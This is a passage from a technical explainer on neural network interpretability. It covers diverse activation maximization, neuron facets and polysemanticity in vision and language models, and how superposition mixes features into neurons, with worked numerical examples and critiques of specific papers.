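where $y(x_i)$ is the unit's activation on image $i$, and $P(x_i)$ is the likelihood of that image under a model of natural images. The distance $d$ compares two images by their activations in the preceding convolutional layer, so a difference counts only if the network registers it. Cadena and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.02 to 20.48, doubling each time. They kept the largest for which the average activation stayed above 80% of the maximum for the model cell, or 90% for units in trained networks. With the right $\lambda$, six images of the model cell spread evenly over all phases.

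The objective uses the smallest distance in the batch because the average can be high even when some images are duplicates. Six images in two groups of three identical images, with opposite phases, have an average pairwise phase difference of 108°, the same as six images spaced 60° apart. The smallest difference is 0° in the first case and 60° in the second, so only the objective based on the smallest difference guarantees six distinct images.

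The term in *Feature Visualization* sums the similarities of all pairs and has the same weakness. Suppose four Gram matrices lie at angles of 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°. Their similarities sum to about 3.6, counting each pair once. If two identical matrices lie at 0° and another identical two at 90°, the sum is only 2, so the batch with duplicates scores as more diverse.

Cadena and colleagues applied their method to the early and middle layers of VGG-19, an image classifier. In the layer conv3_1, they could increase the smallest distance between images at least twofold, and for some units a hundredfold, while losing no more than 10% of the average activation. All 256 units in that layer tolerated more variation than units in a copy of the network with random weights, so much of this tolerance must come from training rather than from the architecture.

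The variation took two main forms. Some units responded to a texture, such as a dark grid on a lighter background, whatever the position and orientation of its lines. Others responded to a shape at a particular place, such as a circle in the lower half of the image, even when its colour and size changed. The early layers of ResNet-50, another classifier trained on the same photographs, had hardly any texture units. Ordinary activation maximization would not have revealed this difference between the two networks.

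The experiments also show that maximizing a whole channel, as *Feature Visualization* mostly does, can lose part of the pattern a unit responds to. One VGG-19 unit responds to a circular pattern at the top right, with rays pointing to the bottom left. When Cadena and colleagues optimized a larger texture so that the unit responded at every position, they got a field of slanted edges without the circle.

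The 90% threshold came from visual inspection, and it applies to the batch's average activation. A batch with five images at full activation and one at 40% would pass. A reader who wants to treat each image as a facet also needs the individual activations.

A diversity term can produce varied images either because a unit responds to several different things or because it is insensitive to a property that varies between the images. For example, a unit that detects circles of any colour can produce images of red and green circles without necessarily containing a separate detector for each. The images alone do not show which explanation is correct.

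### Steering the image towards a chosen facet

CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions, contains neurons with unusually varied facets. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a Spider-Man neuron that responds to photographs of someone in the costume, drawings of the character and the written word "spider". Goh and colleagues choose a facet before generating an image, using themes such as faces, text, logos, poses, architecture and natural scenes, so that the result is not a blend of facets or an arbitrary one.

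For each theme, they collect example images and train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that gives every activation in a lower layer a weight and adds up the results. The probe learns to separate the examples from generic natural images. For the face theme, the examples come from two collections of face photographs. The search then maximizes

$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\bigl(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\bigr)$$

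where $g(x)$ contains the lower-layer activations, $f$ computes the neuron's activation from them, and $w$ holds the probe's weights. The gradient $\nabla f$ gives the effect of a small change in each lower-layer activation on the neuron, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

The simpler objective $f(g(x))+w^{\top}g(x)$ would reward anything typical of the theme. Suppose the lower layer has three activations, for eyes, letters and a plain studio backdrop, and the face probe gives them the weights (1, 0, 1) because portraits often have such backdrops. If the neuron's gradient is (2, 3, 0), it responds to eyes and letters but not backdrops. The probe term $w^{\top}g(x)$ rewards eyes and backdrops equally, so adding a backdrop raises the total even though the neuron doesn't respond to it. The gradient version multiplies each weight by the matching gradient entry, so the backdrop's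 weight becomes $1\times0=0$ and the eyes' weight becomes $1\times2=2$. Goh and colleagues found that the gradient version gave far better images, and they believe this filtering is the reason. Using the same product $g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))$ inside a diversity term also improved the images dramatically.

This method can separate a face from a written name more cleanly than a general reward for difference, but it can only search for themes that someone has already thought of. The probe also pushes the image towards faces, so a face produced by a face-steered search is evidence of a facet only if the image strongly activates the neuron without the second term. Goh and colleagues also looked at hundreds of stimuli before labelling their neurons.

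### Variety from a generative model

The generator-based search described earlier produces images that vary little. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes a later version that increases the variety by adding a learned model of plausible generator codes and a little random noise at every step. Written for an image $x$, the update is

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\varepsilon_1\frac{\partial\log p(y_c\mid x_t)}{\partial x_t}+\varepsilon_2\frac{\partial\log p(x_t)}{\partial x_t}+N(0,\varepsilon_3^2)$$

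The first term after $x_t$ moves the image towards ones in which the chosen unit $y_c$ stands out from the others in its layer, and the second moves it towards realistic images. The noise keeps the search from settling on one peak and can carry it across a shallow valley.

Recent work mostly uses diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture over many small denoising steps. *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023) used predicted brain responses to guide such a model and produced diverse, realistic images for regions of the visual cortex. It left open whether the images actually maximize those regions' responses; testing that would require new brain scans.

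*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for words instead of pixels. A language model fills the gaps in a sentence, Stable Diffusion generates an image from the sentence, and the classifier processes the image. Backpropagating the gradient of the chosen neuron's activation through the whole chain changes which words the language model chooses. The method produces a readable prompt along with the image, whereas the earlier method DiffExplainer optimizes a prompt made of numbers that correspond to no particular words.

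A prompt is limited to what words can express, though. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried DEXTER on a wing-like feature inside the vision model DINOv3. DEXTER's best image reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. This was a single feature, but it shows that a varied set of realistic pictures may barely activate the target.

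Zhou and colleagues avoid prompts and sample images directly from the distribution

$$q_\beta(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of an image under a diffusion model, $s(x)$ is the activation, and $\beta$ sets how much the activation counts. At each denoising step, their method estimates the finished picture and nudges it towards a higher activation. Because it samples instead of looking for one best image, several facets can appear in their own right.

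How often each facet appears depends on the generator and $\beta$ as well as the unit. Suppose the generator draws produce ten times as often as shop fronts, and the activations are again 4 for produce and 5 for shop fronts. With $\beta=1$, the samples contain about 3.7 pictures of produce for every shop front. With $\beta=3$, they contain about two shop fronts for every picture of produce. If the generator never draws shop fronts, the samples will contain none at any $\beta$.

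In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues replaced their general image generator with one trained only on 70,000 faces. One automatic image-quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while another hardly changed. They concluded that explanations depend on the choice of generator, but these scores do not measure which facets appeared or were missing. They also acknowledge that a model of natural images can leave out unnatural patterns that the network uses.

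What the images show also depends on the strength of the activation. For one feature, low-activation samples showed green, court-like surfaces with lines, while high-activation samples showed a tennis ball. A method that keeps only the strongest responses would have missed the court-like surfaces.

Most of these experiments concern features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sparse combination of many learned directions. In a pilot test, Zhou and colleagues also generated four images for each of 100 random neurons and 100 such features, and had the language model GPT-5.4 rate how clearly each set showed a shared concept. 28% of the neurons passed the threshold, compared with 74% of the features. But a neuron with four legitimate facets could fail this test as easily as one that mixes unrelated concepts.

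A useful control is to run the generator without guidance from the unit. If it already produces dogs in ten poses, ten poses in the guided images reveal little about what the unit distinguishes. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison for one feature and found that the guided samples moved further from the unguided ones as the activation rose. The feature therefore shapes the set as a whole, but the comparison does not show how much of the variation is due to the feature and how much the generator would have produced anyway.

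### Why the number of facets remains unknown

A batch of clearly different images that all strongly activate a unit can show that the unit has at least that many facets, but can't rule out others. *Feature Visualization* lists getting a complete view of a feature's facets as an unsolved problem.

Clustering can supply a number of facets for a neuron, but only for a given collection of images. *DUNE* (2026) uses the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN to split neurons of the vision model DINOv2 into subunits. The algorithm sets the number of subunits separately for each neuron, and the published examples range from one to eight. Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, fixed the number of clusters in advance in 2016. A facet missing from the images is not counted. The number also depends on settings such as the minimum cluster size, and a coarser clustering may merge two facets that a person would separate.

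Some units may not have a definite number of preferred images. A complex cell responds to a continuous range of phases, so Cadena and colleagues got six different images because that was the number they requested.

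## Neurons that respond to unrelated concepts

Unit 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1 responds to unrelated concepts, unlike a neuron that responds to both footballs and golf balls because both are balls. *Feature Visualization* shows one ordinary optimized image for this unit next to a batch made with the diversity term, and the batch contains cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues revisited the unit in 2020 and listed cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs as things it responds to.

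The two lists differ in the number of concepts. Someone could treat cat faces and cat legs as two facets of "cat", and group foxes with cats as furry animals. The unit is polysemantic because it also responds to cars, and no ordinary concept covers both a cat and the front of a car.

Polysemantic neurons make it harder to trace how a network works. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the link between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

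### Could cats and cars share a feature?

Olah and colleagues argue that the optimized images for a unit that fires for both cats and cars contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". They therefore reject explanations in which the unit responds to a single thing. One such explanation would be that it detects only a face-like layout, since the front of a car looks a little like a face, with headlights in place of eyes and a grille below them.

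Their argument depends on the fact that an ordinary search starting from noise mostly adds things that raise the activation. Whiskers and shiny paint would not raise the activation of a unit that responded only to two spots above a bar, so neither should appear reliably. The legs are even stronger evidence, since they have neither eyes nor headlights.

The images in the diverse batch for unit 143 in layer mixed4a, described earlier, shared a fur-like texture, and even a spoon that excited the unit had it. By contrast, the batch for unit 55 showed different objects with no such common texture or shape.

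The diversity term weakens the argument, though, because it can make a batch vary in properties that the unit ignores, as with the circles of different colours mentioned earlier. A batch for a detector of the headlight layout could include a furry version and a metallic one, so it would show a cat and a car although the unit detects neither. Dataset examples don't help, because photographs of cats and cars both contain the layout.

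A better test would be to remove the details and measure the activation again. Two spots and a bar on a grey background should excite a layout detector about as strongly as a cat does, and painting out the cat's whiskers should make no difference. Olah and colleagues ran tests like this on neurons that detect curves. Besides optimized images and dataset examples, they used drawings of curves, rotated photographs, the weights leading into the neurons, the later neurons that use them, and a copy of the circuit with hand-set weights. They concede that even all seven together can't rule out some rare second stimulus.

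The argument against a shared feature for unit 55 uses only the optimized images. These make a face-like layout unlikely, mainly because of the legs, but they can't exclude every shared property, since a sceptic can always suggest a more abstract one.

### A turtle with goggles

Unit 22 in the sixth layer of CaffeNet is harder to classify. Its optimized image looks like a turtle combined with a scuba diver. Nguyen and colleagues found turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks among the 15 images that activated the unit most, and suggested that it might stand for "something underwater". But the 1,000 images they used for clustering also included lower-ranked images of bells, human faces and trucks, which don't fit that label.

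Nguyen and colleagues also considered that their clusters might be impure, in which case using more clusters might separate turtles from divers and produce an image of each. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because searches that started from averages of human faces or of cars also ended at a turtle with goggles. The blended image seems to be a real maximum of the unit's activation, as we would expect if the unit adds its responses to several things instead of taking the largest.

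Deconvolution, one of the two pixel-tracing methods mentioned earlier, gave results too noisy to interpret. The other, layer-wise relevance propagation, highlighted the outlines of sharks, turtles and divers, but also of a metal bell, human heads and car wheels. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggested another explanation, that the unit responds to a circular outline vaguely like a pair of goggles.

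The goggles explanation accounts for more of the evidence than the others, including the bells and wheels and the goggles that appear whatever the starting image. However, Nguyen and colleagues thought of it after seeing the heatmaps and did not test it on new images. A simple test would have been to use plain rings on an empty background. A strong response would have suggested that the unit's apparently unrelated concepts share a shape. They concluded that it was unclear what the unit detects.

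### When are two responses facets of one concept?

Training labels determine whether different images that raise a class score show the same concept. Shop fronts and rows of produce are facets of one concept because people labelled both "grocery store". Hidden neurons have no labels, so researchers need other criteria.

One test of whether a neuron responds to unrelated concepts is whether a single description covers everything that excites it and predicts new cases. For a channel that responds to dogs, cats and bears, "animal" covers all three and predicts a response to giraffes. "Cat or car" covers unit 55 just as well but doesn't predict a response to anything else. People have to judge whether a phrase names one concept or joins two, and their judgement depends partly on which words their language has.

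If a shared property excites the neuron by itself, that also suggests the neuron responds to one concept, as the fur texture does for unit 143. Experiments can test this only for properties someone has thought of, and a person studying a supposed dog detector would not think to test it with a photo of a spoon.

Researchers can also compare how the network arrives at each response. *DUNE* records how much each neuron in the preceding layer contributes whenever the chosen neuron fires. It scales these lists of contributions to the same overall magnitude, then groups them by pattern. A neuron that fires for dogs, violins and oceans should give three groups. But the dog-head neurons described earlier receive left-facing and right-facing heads through separate pathways, so this method could put two views of the same concept in different groups. It can also put unrelated concepts in the same group.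 If a neuron one layer earlier already responds to both cats and cars, both concepts may reach the chosen neuron by the same route.

A fourth criterion is how later layers use the neuron. If every later neuron processes the neuron's responses to cats and cars in the same way, the network is using cats and cars as one category, regardless of how people classify them.

Experiments can therefore show whether one property is enough and whether the routes differ. But people have to decide whether a cat and a fox are similar enough to count as one concept, or leave that decision to a model trained on text that people wrote.

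### Scoring a neuron from its strongest responses

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, chose the second option. For each channel of the image classifier ResNet-50, they collected the 50 image patches that activated it most. They converted the patches into vectors with CLIP and divided them into two to five clusters. Three scores then describe the clusters:

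- $S$ measures how well separated they are. It averages $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$ over all patches, where $a$ is a patch's mean distance to its own cluster and $b$ its mean distance to the nearest other one. With $a=0.2$ and $b=0.8$, a patch scores 0.75.
- $Q$ measures how closely the clusters match the class labels of the photographs, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.
- $D$ measures how clearly each cluster has a name. CLIP compares the cluster with 1,602 short texts, and the score is the gap between the best and the second-best match.

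All three scores can be above zero by chance. Gupta and Kumar therefore compare each one with 20 scores from randomized data, count how many standard deviations it lies above their mean, and convert the result to a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for chance. The polysemanticity index is the product:

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\hat S\cdot\hat Q\cdot\hat D$$

The index is 0.125 for a channel at chance on all three and 0.68 for a channel two standard deviations above chance on all three. If one of the three then falls back to chance, the index drops to 0.39.

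In layer4, the last group of layers, a randomly chosen real channel had a higher index than a randomized one 98.7% of the time, compared with 94.0% in layer3, the preceding group. (One sentence of the paper gives 59.9% for layer4, which conflicts with its table and summary.) Most of the high-scoring channels in layer4 had two or three clusters. One of them, channel 1680, responded to column-like structures in about 54% of its patches and to foliage in the rest.

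To randomize the data for $S$, Gupta and Kumar rotate all 50 vectors together, which leaves every distance between them unchanged. $S$ depends only on those distances, so the rotation shouldn't change the clusters or the score. $\hat S$ should then stay near 0.5 for every channel, yet they report that it separates real channels from randomized ones perfectly in layer4. Either the code doesn't do what the paper describes, or this result is wrong. The problem doesn't affect $\hat Q$ and $\hat D$, which separated the two groups 93.4% and 87.4% of the time.

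The index also distinguishes facets from unrelated concepts only through the labels. A channel might have 25 patches showing one breed of dog and 25 showing another, with a separate label for each breed. If the clusters separate the breeds perfectly, $Q$ is 1, as it would be for 25 cats and 25 cars. If the patches instead show shop fronts and produce, all labeled "grocery store", $Q$ is 0.

To test whether the clusters matter to the network, Gupta and Kumar edited images for ten high-scoring channels in layer4, replacing the patch that activated each channel most with a different one. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the channel's usual range. A patch from the channel's other cluster lowered it, as did a patch from an unrelated channel. A patch from the same cluster had almost no effect when pasted elsewhere in the image.

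Gupta and Kumar take this as evidence that the clusters cause the activation. But it is odd that the activation drops when a patch is replaced with one from the other cluster. Patches from both clusters strongly excite the channel, so a channel that responds to cats and to cars should still respond strongly when a car replaces a cat. The new patch may have clashed with its surroundings. If so, the experiment measures how well the patch matches the background as much as how the channel responds to the two concepts.

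The index was also higher in layer4 than in layer3, with the median in layer4 above the 75th percentile in layer3. Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity increases with depth because later layers pack many concepts into few neurons. A simpler explanation is the kind of feature each layer responds to. High-scoring channels in layer3 responded to textures such as fur and stripes, and those in layer4 to things like dog faces and car wheels. Dog faces are easier to name and closer to the class labels than stripes are, so $Q$ and $D$ could rise even if the channels were no more mixed. A mixed neuron also doesn't prove that a layer is short of space. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that polysemantic neurons also arise when features have separate directions that don't line up with the neurons.

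The scores of individual channels are not stable either. When Gupta and Kumar used 40 patches per channel instead of 50, the correlation between the two rankings was only about 0.42, and with ten patches it was 0.21. Replacing CLIP's text encoder with another gave a correlation of 0.21 for $D$. Gupta and Kumar also acknowledge that the strongest patches can miss concepts that moderately activate a channel. The bells and trucks of the turtle unit may be examples of such concepts.

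### Later measures

Gupta and Kumar, in *DPMI*, later proposed a different index. It fits a statistical model that estimates the number of groups in a neuron's responses from the data, and it gives more weight to groups that overlap little. On an artificial benchmark, the index had a rank correlation of 0.755 with the true degree of polysemanticity and did better than seven alternatives. On a small transformer trained to do modular arithmetic, where the true degree is known from mathematical analysis, the correlation fell to 0.255. With a correlation this low, the index can be used to compare large groups of neurons but gives little information about any single one. Across six architectures, language models scored considerably higher than vision models.

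Many earlier clustering methods work on only one type of network or need someone to choose the number of clusters. The method in *SPICE* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) chooses the number separately for each neuron and doesn't rely on architecture-specific rules for passing relevance backward. Lee and colleagues could therefore use it to compare polysemanticity in both convolutional networks and vision transformers, and to study how polysemanticity varies with depth and which pathways produce it.

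### One BERT neuron in several datasets

A language model neuron's apparent meaning can depend heavily on the data used to study it. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, gave the language model BERT a large collection of sentences and read the ones that most activated a chosen neuron in its final layer. These sentences suggested a clear meaning. When the researchers repeated the experiment on the same model with another collection, the neuron seemed to encode something else. For neuron 221, a third collection, BookCorpus, suggested a third meaning.

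Other neurons behaved this way too. The survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets, whereas a neuron with one stable meaning would show only one. A pattern here is a property that a set of sentences shares.

Suppose, for example, that a neuron's activation is $x+y$, where $x$ is higher for sentences about sport and $y$ is higher for questions. In a collection of questions, $y$ hardly varies, so the sentences that activate the neuron most are all about sport, and it looks like a sport detector. In a collection of sports reports, $x$ hardly varies, so the top sentences are questions, and it looks like a question detector. Each label is right for its own collection, but predictions based on either one would often be wrong for other text.

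Bolukbasi and colleagues investigate several causes, including the region of activation space that each dataset occupies, the similarity of neighbouring sentences, and mistakes by the people who labelled the patterns. They distinguish between concept directions that are meaningful only locally, across one dataset, and globally. They recommend testing any proposed meaning on more than one dataset.

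It is less clear what the neurons do encode. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) interprets the result to mean that none of the concepts from the separate datasets reflects what a neuron encodes. In the invented example, however, both labels are partly right. The experiment is strong evidence against labels from a single dataset, but it doesn't show whether the neuron has several meanings or a single unidentified one.

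Some neurons may be less prone to the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that each predict one particular token (a word or part of a word) as the next one, and argues that they should behave consistently in any context. The sentences that most activated them came from at least two parts of The Pile, a varied text collection. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activated most strongly in only one type of text.

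### Searching for text instead of choosing it

A search that generates its own text isn't limited to the examples in a dataset. But it can't change a word gradually, the way an image search can change a pixel's color. The usual solution, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, comes from research on attacking language models. It uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens that might raise the activation, runs the model on a sample of these replacements, and keeps the best one.

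The resulting prompts are often gibberish, much as a free search over images ends in noise. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore reward fluency too. For a prompt $t$, their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), in effect maximizes

$$a(t)-\lambda H(t)$$

where $a(t)$ is the activation and $H(t)$ measures how unlikely the language model finds the prompt, averaged over its tokens. The method improves a whole population of prompts at once. As *ADAPT* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, explains, each member of the population uses a different balance between the two goals. Suppose one prompt has an activation of 10 and $H=8$, and another has an activation of 6 and $H=3$. With $\lambda=0.5$ the first wins by 6 to 4.5, and with $\lambda=1$ the second wins by 3 to 2. The result is a range of prompts, from fluent ones that activate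 the unit weakly to garbled ones that activate it strongly.

Thompson and colleagues applied the method to neurons, output scores and arbitrary directions in activation space, and compared the resulting prompts with dataset examples. They see its main advantage as producing prompts slightly outside the normal range of text, which a dataset would not contain.

When a unit responds to several unrelated concepts, the variety of prompts in the population can be misleading. The prompts differ in how much fluency they sacrifice, but the objective doesn't reward them for differing in meaning, so they might all show the same concept. A single prompt could also combine words from two concepts, like the turtle and the diver, and a reader would have to work out which words mattered.

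*ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for fluent text that activates a chosen feature or triggers a chosen behaviour, adds two versions of the method that aim for strong activation with better fluency. In one, a large language model regularly writes new variations of the best prompts. In the other, the search freezes the tokens with the highest activation and a second model rewrites the text around them. Freezing these tokens seems likely to keep the search on the first concept it finds, while freely written variations might occasionally reach another.

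### Several descriptions for one unit

Many tools for explaining language models produce one short description per unit. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that this produces vague generalizations for neurons that respond to unrelated concepts, and instead repeatedly refines explanations against the neuron's measured activations. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, similarly argue that automatic explanations of the directions learned by sparse autoencoders tend to be too broad.

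In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) produce five descriptions of each unit. They take 1,000 text excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of the unit's activations, so the sample includes weaker responses as well as the strongest. They group the excerpts into five clusters by meaning, then show the 20 strongest from each cluster to a language model, which describes what those 20 have in common. One neuron that earlier research had called possibly monosemantic received five very different descriptions.

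To test a description, Kopf and colleagues have a language model write ten texts that fit it. They then calculate how often one of these texts activates the unit more strongly than a random text does. A score of 0.5 means the description is no better than chance. The table compares the score of the best method with one description per unit, the average score of PRISM's five descriptions, and the score of the best of the five.

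| Units tested | Best single description | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small, sparse autoencoder | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope, sparse autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasize the last column, but it gives their method five chances and the others only one. If the scores of useless descriptions were spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, the best of five would still average about 0.63. The average of five is a fairer comparison. For GPT-2 XL, the five descriptions are on average as accurate as the best single one, so the extra descriptions add detail without reducing accuracy. For the other three types of unit, the five are less accurate on average.

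Kopf and colleagues also measure how similar a unit's five descriptions are, and treat low similarity as a sign of polysemanticity. This makes the fixed number of clusters less of a problem, because a unit with one meaning should get five similar descriptions. They found no consistent change in polysemanticity with depth, unlike Gupta and Kumar, who found one in ResNet-50.

Seven people read the clusters for eight units, wrote their own descriptions and rated how closely these were related, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same concept). Overall, their ratings agreed well with the automatic scores. For one mixed neuron in GPT-2 XL, the human rating was 0.40 and the automatic score was 0.38. This agreement supports the way the method scores a set of descriptions. However, because the participants saw clusters that the method had already formed, they could not notice a concept that the clustering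 had missed or split in two.

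## How superposition lets other features raise a neuron's activation

In the earlier one-number example, the unit took the larger of two responses, so the search ended at either a shop front or produce, never a mixture. Most neurons in a trained network add up their inputs instead. If cats and cars both contribute to the sum, an image can raise the activation by showing some of each. With superposition, this can happen even when the search maximizes the correct direction for "cat" instead of a neuron.

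### Activations as sums of features

Write the activations of all neurons in a layer as one vector $h$, and suppose that

$$h=\sum_i a_i f_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the input, and $f_i$ is its feature direction, a vector with one entry for each neuron. Each entry is the feature's *loading* on that neuron. If "cat" has a loading of 0.8 on a neuron and "car" has a loading of 0.6, the neuron's value is $0.8\,a_{\text{cat}}+0.6\,a_{\text{car}}$.

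Only the step from strengths to activations is linear, and the strengths themselves can depend on the pixels in complicated ways. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, argue that storing features linearly is useful to a network because a neuron in the next layer can then pick out a feature in a single step. The linear model doesn't fit every case. Shi and colleagues cite work on language models in which some quantities vary along curves and some concepts take up several dimensions.

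The equation also assumes that "cat" and "car" are the right features. We could call the mixture of 0.8 cat and 0.6 car a single feature without changing the algebra, and the neuron would then count as monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues treat cat and car as features and "cat+car" as a mixture. Their working definition of a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They admit that this definition is slightly circular, and nobody can check whether a property meets it by looking only at the network in question.

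### The constraint decides whether a blend appears

The sum has no maximum until something limits the strengths. The best input for the cat-and-car neuron depends on the form of that limit:

| Limit on the strengths | Cat | Car | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares add up to at most 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Strengths add up to at most 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Each strength is at most 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

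Under the limit on the sum of squared strengths, lowering the cat from 1 to 0.8 reduces the activation by 0.16 but allows a car of strength 0.6, which adds 0.36. The best input is therefore a blend, with an activation of 1.0, compared with 0.8 for the cat alone. If the strengths themselves must add up to 1, adding some of the car means removing an equal amount of the cat, which lowers the activation, so the best input is a pure cat. If each strength has its own cap, adding the car doesn't require reducing the cat, so the best input contains both at full strength.

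In practice, the search constrains the image rather than the feature strengths, so the regularizer only indirectly affects which case applies. The search is close to having a separate cap on each strength when the image has room for a cat beside a car, and closer to having a limit on their sum when the neuron covers a patch with room for only one object.

None of these three limits gives the neuron a second local maximum. Under the limit on the sum, activation keeps rising as a search moves from a pure car to a pure cat. Separate images of cats and cars, like those for unit 55 in mixed4e, require a further condition, such as a half-formed object counting for less than half of a complete one. Suppose the limit is $\sqrt{a_{\text{cat}}}+\sqrt{a_{\text{car}}}\le 1$. An even mixture then has a strength of 0.25 for each object and an activation of 0.35, while the pure cat at 0.8 and the pure car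 at 0.6 are both local maxima.

The same two loadings can therefore produce a blend, a single concept, or either concept depending on where the optimization starts. So a blend like the turtle with goggles doesn't show that the network connects turtles with divers.

### Why a network stores overlapping features

A layer with $m$ neurons has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular feature directions. To find out when a network stores more features than that, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data whose features they knew. Each input $x$ lists the strengths of $n$ features. A feature has strength zero with probability $S$, its *sparsity*, and otherwise a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, with $m<n$, and tries to restore it:

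$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. The bias $b$ adds a constant to each output, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with more weight on features that the experimenters made more important.

Before the bias and the ReLU, output $i$ is

$$f_i\cdot h=a_i\,\lVert f_i\rVert^2+\sum_{j\ne i}a_j\,(f_i\cdot f_j)$$

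The first term comes from the feature itself. The rest is *interference*, the false signal from other active features whose directions overlap with $f_i$.

In one experiment, the network had five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were always active, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with opposite directions in each pair. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU did not store more features than they had dimensions at any sparsity.

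Shi and colleagues work through a smaller case that shows why sparsity matters. Two features that are either on or off share a single number, $h=a_1-a_2$. If only the first is on, $h$ is 1, and if only the second is on, $h$ is −1. Applying a ReLU to $h$ and another to $-h$ recovers both cases exactly. This fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and both outputs are 0. If each is on 5% of the time, independently of the other, this happens for one input in 400, and the expected squared error is 0.005. Storing only one feature and always outputting 0 for the other gives an error of 0.05, ten times as much. Sharing the number gives the lower error as long as each feature is on less than half the time.

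Features that hardly ever occur together interfere even less when they overlap. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on sets of features of which only one could be active at a time. The networks tended to give these features overlapping directions, most often opposite ones. When features usually occurred together, the networks kept the features' directions perpendicular if there were enough dimensions.

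Training error is measured only on inputs that occur in the data. If no training image contains both a cat and a car, training does not penalize the network for responding incorrectly to an image that contains both. Activation maximization can produce that image, so it can reach combinations of features whose overlap was never penalized in training.

Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. The artificial features are independent or correlated in simple ways, and the network's only task is to copy its input.

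### A car detector that becomes part of the dog detectors

InceptionV1 has a neuron in layer mixed4c that detects cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues read its incoming weights and found that it responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car signal over a number of neurons that seem mainly to detect other things, particularly dogs, and has no equally pure car detector.

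An invented example shows how later layers could still tell a car from a dog feature. Suppose four neurons each detect a different dog feature, with a loading of 1, and a car raises all four by 0.5. A later neuron can detect the car by halving the sum of the four activations, which gives 1 for a car and 0.5 for a single dog feature. A bias of −0.5 followed by a ReLU then removes the false signal from the dog feature. But two dog features at once also give 1, which is harmless only if they rarely occur together.

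Suppose we maximize the first of the four neurons, whose value is $a_{\text{dog}}+0.5\,a_{\text{car}}$. If the squares of the feature activations can sum to at most 1, the best input contains half as much car as dog and reaches 1.12. The search would therefore add traces of wheels and windows to the image, even though the neuron looks like a dog detector.

The network had already isolated cars in one neuron before it mixed them with dogs. This is evidence against one explanation Olah and colleagues considered, that networks mix the two because the computations that detect them are hard to disentangle. They suggest that the mixing saves neurons for more important tasks. The weights directly show the mixing, but not the reason for it. Olah and colleagues did not count the features in the layer, so the circuit doesn't establish that the network had too few neurons to give each feature its own.

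### Rotation and chance can also mix a neuron

A neuron with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 can exist without any superposition. In a layer with two neurons, suppose the cat direction is $(0.8,-0.6)$ and the car direction is $(0.6,0.8)$. These directions are perpendicular, so the features are not in superposition, yet both neurons respond to both features. Maximizing the first neuron under a limit on squares gives the same blend as before. But the combination $0.8h_1-0.6h_2$ equals the cat's strength exactly, because the car's contributions cancel, so maximizing it gives a cat with no car.

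When features only lie at an angle to the neurons, as here, choosing the right direction separates them. This usually stops working when the same two neurons also represent a third feature, such as "bird". To exclude cars, the direction must be perpendicular to the car direction, and the two-neuron plane contains only one such line. Reading along that line picks up birds as well as cats, unless the bird and car directions lie on the same line.

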